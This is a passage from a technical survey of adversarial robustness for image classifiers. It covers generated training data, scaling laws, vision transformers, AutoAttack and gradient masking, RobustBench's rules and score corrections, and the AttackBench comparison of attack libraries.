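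These gaps are too large to be noise, since the WRN-28-10 without extra images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points over ten runs. But the networks in the bottom row also trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400, so some of the 2.5 to 2.7 points between the last two rows may come from longer training. An epoch here means 50,000 images, whatever their source.

### One network, different images

Results for WRN-70-16 from three papers show how much data alone might change robust accuracy. The first and third rows come from the 2020 study of training settings by Gowal's team. The last row comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which used a newer diffusion model, EDM.

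| Extra images for WRN-70-16 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated by EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The range is 13.6 points, nearly twice the gap between ResNet-18 and WRN-70-16. Better images can also make up for a much smaller network. With 20 million EDM images, WRN-28-10 reaches 67.31%, higher than WRN-70-16 with 100 million images from the older generator.

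Two comparisons are within a single paper. Real images add 8.7 points over no extra images, and 100 million generated images add 2.5 points over 1 million, perhaps partly because of longer training. The last two rows match in batch size and number of epochs, but they come from different teams, whose recipes may differ in other ways. Other pairs are even harder to compare. For example, the two WRN-28-10 results with 100 million older images (63.38%) and 20 million EDM images (67.31%) also differ in batch size (1,024 and 2,048) and training length (2,000 and 2,400 epochs).

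Gowal and colleagues isolated the effect of image quality by training WRN-28-10 with one million images from each of five generators. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% | 0.9 |
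| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | 1.1 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 1.6 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | 3.7 |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.15 | 60.73% | 6.3 |

The Gaussian produces little more than coloured blurs, so even its 0.9-point gain is surprising, although that is only a little over two standard deviations. The choice of generator has a much larger effect. FID does not fully predict the benefit, since StyleGAN2 has the better FID but the diffusion model gives the larger gain.

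The gains vary across datasets. One million generated images added 4.1 points on SVHN and 5.1 on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet gain is harder to interpret because the generator was trained on the full ImageNet, which contains far more data than the Tiny ImageNet training set. On ImageNet, generated images added only 0.9 points for a ResNet-152. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the gains from earlier attempts on ImageNet as limited.

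### How much is left for the method

Differences between training methods are smaller. On WRN-34-10 without extra data, RobustBench lists TRADES at 53.08% and adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, at 56.17%. Later WRN-34-10 entries that appear to use only CIFAR-10 reach 58.04%, about 5 points above TRADES. The only two WRN-34-10 entries with higher scores, 60.27% and 62.83%, used extra images.

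Even those 5 points are not all due to the methods, because weight decay alone can raise the robust accuracy of TRADES by 2 to 3 points. When teams start from the same recipe and images, the gains shrink further. Compared with the results of Wang and colleagues, a new loss function raised WRN-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.73%, and a redesigned version of WRN-70-16, RaWRN-70-16, reached 71.07% instead of 70.69%. Each gain is about 0.4 points, roughly one standard deviation across the ten runs of Gowal and colleagues. A new method that also adds images or enlarges the network can easily gain ten times as much.

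### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the joint effects of network size, number of images and image quality in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. In more than 200 runs, they used almost every image only once, so a larger dataset always meant more new images.

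They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With N parameters, D training images and an FID of F, it can be written as

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that depends only on image quality. A separate linear fit converts the loss L to accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496L. This accuracy is measured under a 40-step PGD attack and tends to be about 1 point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

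For the largest network (N = 316 million) with 100 million of the best images (F = 1.65), the three terms are 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to 0.731, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71.0%. From there, the formula predicts these gains:

- Doubling the number of parameters adds 0.7 points.
- Doubling the number of images adds 1.2 points.
- Images of perfect quality (F = 0) add 3.5 points.

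The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and dataset size. Each training step takes about 27 times the work of one forward pass through the network, compared with 3 times for ordinary training, because it includes ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss. Total computing is about 7,822 × N × D operations. For high-quality images, the best network size grows roughly as the 0.48 power of computing and the best dataset size as the 0.52 power, so both should grow at about the same rate.

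By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same compute to train WRN-82-8 on more images. It has less than a third as many parameters and scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than WRN-70-16. Their best network, WRN-94-16, reached 73.71%, the highest robust accuracy at the time. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. The generated images came from a pool of 300 million.

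The formula predicted results for two generator settings that the team had left out of the fit, which supports using it within the tested range. It fits the worst images poorly, and its predictions far outside that range are less reliable. With unlimited parameters and perfect images, only the floor of 0.48 would remain, giving an accuracy of about 90%. A second formula, which fits all seven settings, puts the floor at 0.52, or about 87% by the same conversion. Approaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

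Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling exists because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46% if people labeled all the other attacked images correctly. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, either because no object was clear or because the attack had produced a convincing object of another class. Removing these raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

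The human figure closely matches the predicted ceiling, which is suggestive, but it comes from only three people, all of whom knew the project. The invalid images also came from attacks on one particular network, and attacks on another would make different images invalid. A corrected score therefore cannot be compared directly with ordinary scores for other models.

In some settings, network size matters at least as much as the amount of training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 ImageNet models against attacks that mask, corrupt or restyle images without access to the model's internals. Ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points on average, while ten times more parameters lowered it by 13.4. These attacks have no ε limit, and larger models in the sample tended to have more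 training data, so the results are weak evidence about robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Vision transformers overtake wide residual networks

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack (74.94% in one of its tables). Its comparison with earlier wide residual networks uses the same batch size and the same generated images, the 50 million EDM images of Wang and colleagues.

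| Network | Parameters | Epochs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

The reported gain in robust accuracy over RaWRN-70-16 is 3.9 points, of which 2.8 come from training five times longer. At equal training length, the gain is 1.1 points. The smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, beats RaWRN-70-16 only at some weights of the TRADES penalty. Wu and colleagues tried several weights and got between 70.69% and 71.31%.

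The comparison with Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% is stronger evidence for transformers. Both networks trained for 10,000 epochs, but ViT-L/2 had fewer parameters and trained on fewer distinct images of slightly lower quality. Wu and colleagues used the Lion optimiser instead of SGD, but that probably does not explain the lead, because switching WRN-28-10 to Lion raised its score by only 0.1 points.

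Transformers depend heavily on extra images. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, its robust accuracy was 56.85% under PGD with 40 steps, compared with 73.77% when they used nine generated images for every real one. The ranking of architectures can therefore change with the data, and a benchmark without extra images may favour convolutional networks.

The RobustBench model list does not include the transformer result and still ranks the 73.71% network first. The 75.28% that Bunzel recorded appears to belong to MeanSparse, a modification of that network, but the list gives MeanSparse's robust accuracy as 73.10%. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still build on generated images, but also train the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations. They report consistent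 gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Do generated images give away the test set?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that generated images inflate these scores. A generator that produces millions of images will, by chance, produce some that closely resemble test images, so a model trained on them has in effect trained on near-copies of the test images. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage". They measured resemblance in feature space, by comparing the representations that a network computes from two images instead of their pixels.

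They report that the generated datasets resembled the test set much more closely than the original training images did, and that the test images with the closest generated counterparts gained the most robustness. They also found that training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

Earlier experiments support a different view, that more data is a legitimate route to robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 generators only on the training set, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) says the same of the EDM generator that produced Wang and colleagues' images. These generators never saw the test images, so they could not have copied them. Any resemblance between generated and test images must come from what the training and test sets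 have in common, which is also what a classifier needs to learn.

Gowal and colleagues also checked whether their generated images were unusually close to the test set. They took 10,000 images each from the diffusion model, the training set and the test set, and found the nearest neighbour of every generated image. It was a training image in 29.29% of cases and a test image in 29.17%, so the generated images were not biased towards either set. This is compatible with the first finding of Pan and colleagues, because a set of millions of images will contain closer matches to almost any picture, including new ones, than a set of 50,000.

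Extra images that resemble the test set can improve robustness even if none of them are leaked test images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted 6 million generated images into ten groups by their closeness to the real distribution, as measured by a trained discriminator. A ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 training images plus the closest group was up to 4 points more robust than one trained with the farthest group. More realistic images would help on any test set drawn from the same source.

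The 1% result needs careful interpretation because the images were chosen for their similarity to the test set. Ordinary training with generated images does not use the test set to design the training data. The result suggests that a small number of well-chosen images can provide most of the robustness gain on a known test set, but it does not show that robustness from the full dataset would disappear on a new test set.

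A useful test would be to collect fresh images from the same source after the generator has been trained. If generated data gives the same gain on these images, the gain is real generalisation. An artificial experiment by Gowal and colleagues suggests that it is. They treated BigGAN images as real data, trained networks on some of them and tested on 10,000 unseen ones. Networks with enough capacity made very few errors under attack. However, BigGAN images are less varied than photographs, so the result may not carry over to CIFAR-10.

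Even a real gain in robust accuracy from extra images is not evidence of a better training method. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark avoids this problem by banning extra images. A comparison that allows them can still be fair if every method trains on the same images for the same number of epochs.

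## Attack strength, AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

A comparison between two models is unfair if the attack works much better on one of them, even when both train on the same images for the same number of epochs. This happens easily with PGD because its strength depends on the number of steps and restarts, the step size and the loss function, and no single combination suits every model.

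Croce and Hein measured some of these effects on 43 published models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They ran PGD at three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. They also ran APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, for the same number of steps. They ran each attack with three losses: cross-entropy, the CW loss (the highest wrong score minus the correct one) and their own difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). The table gives average robust accuracy over the 43 models. The PGD column shows results with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

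| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowers the average robust accuracy under PGD by about 4.4 points, and switching to APGD lowers it by another 1 to 2 points. The differences are bigger on some individual models. For one model, the CW loss gave a robust accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did.

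"PGD-1000" may be hardly stronger than PGD with far fewer steps. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on well-known models, with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at the smallest step sizes, which did not give better final results.

Restarts repeat the search from new random points, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Enough restarts can make up for a simple attack, but they take a lot of computation. One defence paper used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image, and measured 52.81% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein's ensemble, AutoAttack, came within 0.03 points of that figure with at most 1,900 gradient iterations per image plus a gradient-free search.

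Giving the attack a target also helps. An untargeted attack looks for any wrong label, while a targeted one aims at one chosen wrong label at a time. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, APGD with nine targets beat untargeted APGD with five restarts on 35 of 36 models. Robust accuracy was usually a few points lower under the targeted attack, but for one model it fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

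### Gradient masking

The simplest case of gradient masking comes from the cross-entropy loss itself. Let z_i be the model's raw score (logit) for class i, p_i the probability computed from the scores, and y the correct class. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the scores for four classes are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, then p_y is about 0.86 and PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label for any image, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability of the second class drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The computer stores p_y as 1 and the other probabilities as 0, so every term in the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

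Croce and Hein had to rescale the scores of one CIFAR-10 model, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack ensemble lowered it to 40.22%. Another network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under targeted APGD with DLR.

Gradient masking has other sources too. When a model rounds its inputs to a few levels, its output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A model with random components gives a different gradient each time. Neither property removes the harmful input changes.

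A gradient attack is easy to check against a black-box attack. If the black-box attack finds more errors, the gradient attack has probably failed, because an attacker who knows a model's weights should do at least as well as one who can only query it. The remedy is often an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence after studying how it works. If the defence rounds its inputs, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients.

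### AutoAttack step by step

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no such expertise. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, with the same settings for every dataset, model and norm:

1. APGD on cross-entropy, one run of 100 iterations.
2. Targeted APGD on DLR, nine runs of 100 iterations, each aimed at a different wrong class.
3. Targeted FAB, again with nine targets and 100 iterations each.
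4. Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries.

Each CIFAR-10 image has only nine wrong classes, so the targeted attacks cover all of them. On datasets with more classes, they target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image.

APGD starts with a large step of 2ε, to explore the whole allowed region, and takes smaller steps only when progress slows. In a 100-iteration run, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at that check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each update also includes momentum, with a weight of 0.75 on the new step and 0.25 on the previous one.

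The second attack replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the scores in descending order. The difference-of-logits ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

For the earlier scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives (300 − 500)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5 because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged, since the numerator and denominator are both differences. The CW loss uses only the numerator, so it doesn't change when a constant is added, but it does change when the scores are rescaled. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the image is misclassified.

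AutoAttack uses a version aimed at a particular wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac12\,(s_3+s_4)}$$

The denominator has to change because t might be the third-ranked class. With the old denominator, the two parts of the fraction would then be equal in size but opposite in sign, so the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did.

The last two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and succeeds if that change is no larger than ε. It follows the gradients of the scores instead of the gradient of a loss, which helps against some forms of gradient masking. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that make the correct class less likely, so it needs no gradients.

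Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it, so the result is the worst case for each image. The next table shows why this matters for five CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255 or 0.031. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
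|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For TRADES, the three gradient attacks give similar results, and the ensemble adds almost nothing to the best of them. Each of the other rows contains at least one attack that fails badly. FAB left the k-winners-take-all model at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, and Square left the model with Jacobian regularisation at 71.43%, although targeted APGD reduced it to almost zero. Targeted APGD was the most dependable attack in the study, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. The largest gaps for the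 others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

### How far published figures fell

For many models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was much lower than the published figure. Of 49 deterministic models, which always return the same output for the same image, 13 dropped by more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those dropped by more than 30. The largest drop was on MNIST, from a published 64.25% to 0.00%. Some of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, so the choice of images may explain a small part of some drops.

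Models that rely on plain adversarial training lost much less. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of TRADES fell by a similar amount. These uneven drops changed the rankings. Adversarial interpolation was 12 points more robust than TRADES by the published figures, but almost 17 points less robust under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein also tested nine settings of defences with random components, averaging each gradient over 20 passes through the model. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a small random fluctuation can restore the correct label.

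Croce and colleagues' RobustBench tutorial shows this kind of drop on a small scale. It uses 50 CIFAR-10 test images and a WRN-28-10 trained with extra data. The model labels 46 of the unaltered images correctly.

| Attack | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from the Foolbox library | 29 of 50 | 58% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| APGD on DLR, run on the survivors | 26 of 50 | 52% |

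Each stronger attack breaks one or two more of the 50 images, and each image changes the robust accuracy by 2 points. The example shows that stronger attacks lower the measured robust accuracy, but 52% is a poor estimate for this model, which has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on the full test set of 10,000 images. On that set, APGD on cross-entropy alone gives 61.74% and targeted APGD alone gives 59.54%, so the other three attacks together break only one more image.

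### RobustBench's rules

AutoAttack works well on ordinary networks, but a model can defeat it without being robust. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict the models that RobustBench accepts. There are three conditions:

- **The gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general.** Otherwise, gradient attacks fail and only weaker methods remain. BPDA can help, but someone has to adapt it to each model.
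- **The model must be deterministic.** Randomness makes gradients noisy, and averaging them is not always enough. The label of a given image can also change from run to run, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- **Making a prediction must not involve an optimisation loop.** Some defences solve a small optimisation problem for each image before classifying it. Computing gradients through that process is very hard or very expensive, and attackers usually need losses designed by hand.

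These rules exclude some legitimate ideas along with the bad ones. For example, they exclude randomness, which some methods use to prove robustness. Croce and colleagues accept this bias because they consider a reliable evaluation more important than openness to every defence. They say they will drop a rule once a reliable standard test exists for the models it excludes.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a checkpoint on which the team can run AutoAttack. Authors who have not yet shared a checkpoint can submit their own AutoAttack result, but the team marks it as unverified and may remove it later.

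AutoAttack also prints a warning that its result is doubtful when it detects the symptom described above, where Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The k-winners-take-all model prompted this rule. Each of its layers keeps only the strongest signals and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the input can make the output jump. Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks, which suggested that further harmful changes remained to be found. Giving Square Attack 30 random restarts instead of one reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Other warnings appear when a model seems to break one of the three conditions.

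Most of the networks can be downloaded from a collection called the Model Zoo. Loading one takes two lines of code, which avoids common errors caused by small differences in architecture and input scaling. The Model Zoo also makes it easier to test new attacks on a wider range of models. Researchers used to test them mainly on the models of Mądry and colleagues and on TRADES, where little room for improvement was left. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the best known attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best. An attack tuned to these models may also work less well on others.

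### The "best known" column and its corrections

For each model, RobustBench lists the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest that any valid attack has produced. Every attack gives an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lower figure is always the better estimate, and the leaderboard ranks models by it.

In 2024, Carlini pasted the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks into a test question for a language model, which preserved the footnotes behind these corrections. In that copy, the two figures differ for 14 of 95 entries. Eleven of the corrections come from papers by Gowal's team and its collaborators, who added another targeted attack to AutoAttack in their own evaluations. These corrections are tiny, between 0.01 and 0.13 points. The other three are larger:

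| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Source of the lower figure | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts | Yes |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | APGD examples made on another network | Yes |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | The authors' own adaptive AutoAttack | No |

The neural ODE model adds a block based on differential equations to a robust WRN-70-16 from an earlier paper. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack would have ranked it first in the table. But images that APGD had altered to fool the earlier network also fooled many copies of the new one, and the corrected figure ranked it twelfth. Attacking the earlier network avoided whatever obstacle the new block had created for gradients.

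MixedNUTS combines an accurate ResNet-152 with a robust WRN-70-16 to get 95.19% clean accuracy. It also adapts AutoAttack to this mixture and reports the resulting robust accuracy, which is 0.37 points lower than the standard AutoAttack score. The difference is small, but it shows that a model without a warning can still have an inflated AutoAttack score.

MeanSparse is a more important case because it affects the top of the leaderboard. It modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it sets every internal signal that is close to its average to exactly that average. The idea is that these small variations contribute little to clean accuracy but help an attacker.

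The idea seemed to work when measured with AutoAttack. In all four tracks, the leader that Bunzel recorded has the same clean accuracy as a MeanSparse entry in the RobustBench model list, but the list gives a lower robust accuracy than Bunzel recorded. The next table compares these four models with the unmodified networks they appear to come from, judging by architecture and clean accuracy.

| Track | Unmodified network | MeanSparse, as Bunzel recorded it | MeanSparse, model list |
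|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse's apparent gains of 1.6 to 2.6 points become losses of 0.4 to 0.6 points. The list's two other MeanSparse entries also score below their unmodified versions. For one of them, a RaWRN-70-16, MeanSparse had seemed to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the listed figure is 68.94%.

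The model list includes no reason for the corrections, but the design of MeanSparse suggests gradient masking. When a signal is close enough to its average, the operation MeanSparse adds outputs a constant, so its gradient is zero. A gradient-based attack then gets no information through that signal, even though a larger change could push it out of the flat zone. BPDA works around this by computing gradients as if the operation passed the signal through unchanged.

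There is no longer evidence that MeanSparse makes networks more robust, but the small losses do not prove that it makes them less robust. The unmodified networks were probably tested with weaker attacks, and their figures might also fall a little under equally strong ones.

A smaller inconsistency is that seven entries, including TRADES and the k-winners-take-all model, use ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255, according to the footnotes in Carlini's copy. This makes the budget 1.2% smaller. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES, the smaller budget raised its robust accuracy by about 0.3 points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores. For example, a WRN-34-20 with 53.57% at 0.031 ranks just above two models with 53.51% and 53.42% at 8/255.

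### Fixed attacks or adaptive attacks

Researchers disagree about how far a fixed set of attacks can be trusted. Supporters of adaptive attacks argue that authors can tune a defence to any fixed test, even unintentionally. A defence tuned to AutoAttack may block only its four attacks, while a real attacker would study the defence first. The corrections to k-winners-take-all, the neural ODE and probably MeanSparse fit this pattern, since a small amount of tailoring exposed errors of 2 to 11 points.

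The case for fixed attacks is mostly practical. An adaptive attack takes time and skill, and its result depends on who designs it. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that many defences could be broken even though their authors had tried to test them adaptively. Croce and Hein found inflated figures in papers where researchers had tried to follow published guidelines. An earlier site, RobustML, collected robustness claims and relied on outside volunteers to test them, but Croce and colleagues report that too few evaluations arrived to give an overview of the field.

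The two camps are closer than this suggests. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench website describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites people to submit lower robust accuracy figures. The open question is how much a model can differ from an ordinary network before AutoAttack alone is not enough to evaluate it.

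On the RobustBench leaderboard, a further strong attack changed the AutoAttack result by at most 0.13 points for standard architectures with ordinary adversarial training. The large corrections all involve models with an unusual component between the input and the output. It therefore seems reasonable to accept AutoAttack figures for new training methods on standard networks, and to ask for an adaptive attack when a defence changes how the network computes its output.

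For 81 of the 95 entries, however, the two columns show the same number, which may mean that an adaptive attack found nothing further or that nobody tried one. For about a third of the entries, the warning column is just marked "Unknown". The "best known" ranking thus compares some models that people have attacked carefully with others that have had only the standard test.

### Robustness at more than one ε

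Even a perfect attack at one value of ε measures robustness only at that value, and models can rank differently at another. In 2020, Dong and colleagues addressed this with robustness curves, which plot a model's accuracy against ε over a range of values.

Results from Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, show how much a single point can hide. Durgule trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, using adversarial training at two budgets. These are the accuracies under PGD-20 with three restarts:

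| Training budget | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The first network is slightly better than the second on unaltered images, slightly worse at ε = 0.1 and almost useless at ε = 0.2. A benchmark that used only ε = 0.1 would make the two look nearly equal.

Durgule's main claim is less convincing. Durgule recorded the loss at every step of the attack and concluded that these trajectories are a poor indicator of robustness, because the two networks had similar losses but robust accuracies 60 points apart. But the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar losses.

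Robustness curves also help detect failed attacks. Once ε is large enough to turn every image grey, accuracy must fall to chance. A curve that flattens out well above that level means the attack is failing. Drawing a curve does not require a separate attack at each ε, because FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, and the sizes of these changes give an estimate of accuracy at every ε.

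Plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size does not correct for a weak attack. JEM-10, a randomised classifier that Croce and Hein tested, had published robust accuracies of 72.6% at 4/255 and 47.6% at 8/255. AutoAttack lowered these to 47.97% and 9.92%, so a curve through the published values would have been about 25 percentage points too high at 4/255 and 38 too high at 8/255.

According to Croce and colleagues, Dong and colleagues' own benchmark had a similar weakness. It covered only three ℓ∞ defences and two ℓ2 defences on CIFAR-10, left out some of the strongest attacks, and in a few cases gave higher robustness than the original papers. These faults come from the choice of attacks and models, and a curve drawn with AutoAttack would avoid most of them. RobustBench still uses one ε per track, which makes ranking simple but hides these crossovers.

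### How current the leaderboard is

RobustBench grew quickly at first and then slowed. The original paper included 39 downloadable CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks, and the current software lists 76. For ImageNet, the number rose from 5 to 30. But the newest entries in the software's list date from 2024, and its last news item is from May 2022. In June 2025, the RobustBench website still gave the number of models as "80+", although the software listed more than 200 entries across its tracks.

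The live leaderboard can be more current than the list in the software, but in the scores that Bunzel published in 2026, a MeanSparse model from June 2024 still led each of the four tracks under AutoAttack. RobustBench remains a good source of checkpoints and corrected figures for models up to 2024, but its model list omits the vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues, so first place is no longer a reliable guide to the best published result.

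## Bugs and differences between attack libraries

Many researchers use attacks from public libraries such as Foolbox, TorchAttacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Two libraries can implement the same attack differently, and either version may contain bugs. Some bugs weaken the attack and others let it exceed its perturbation budget, and both kinds have reached published papers.

### How AttackBench compares implementations

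*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, counting an implementation once for each norm. The code came from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors. All 102 ran on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 also ran on four ImageNet models. The team left most settings at their defaults, so the results show roughly what a user gets without tuning.

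AttackBench gives each attack 2,000 queries per image. A forward pass, which computes the model's output, counts as one query, and so does a backward pass, which computes a gradient. An ordinary attack uses one of each per step, so it can take about 1,000 steps. AttackBench counts the queries by wrapping the model in code, which leaves the attack unchanged. Once the attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the best altered image so far, because some implementations return the last one they tried even if an earlier one was better.

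To compare fixed-ε attacks such as PGD with minimum-change attacks such as FAB, AttackBench runs each fixed-ε attack at up to ten values of ε. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it brackets the smallest value that works, then narrows the bracket. All these runs share the 2,000 queries.

The sizes of the successful changes give a robustness curve for each attack. AttackBench also draws a best-known curve, or envelope, from the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the point where the envelope reaches zero. If A is the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the envelope, the attack's optimality score is

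$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

Suppose a model labels four of five images correctly, so ρ is 0.8. The smallest known harmful changes for those four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, in units of 1/255. The envelope drops by 0.2 at each of these values, ε₀ is 8, and A* is 4.0. Another attack needs changes of 2, 5, 8 and 12 for the same images, which gives an area of 4.6 up to ε₀. Its score is (6.4 − 4.6)/(6.4 − 4.0) = 0.75, or 75%. An attack that matches the envelope scores 100%, and one that finds no harmful changes up to ε₀ scores zero. The final score is an average over the models.

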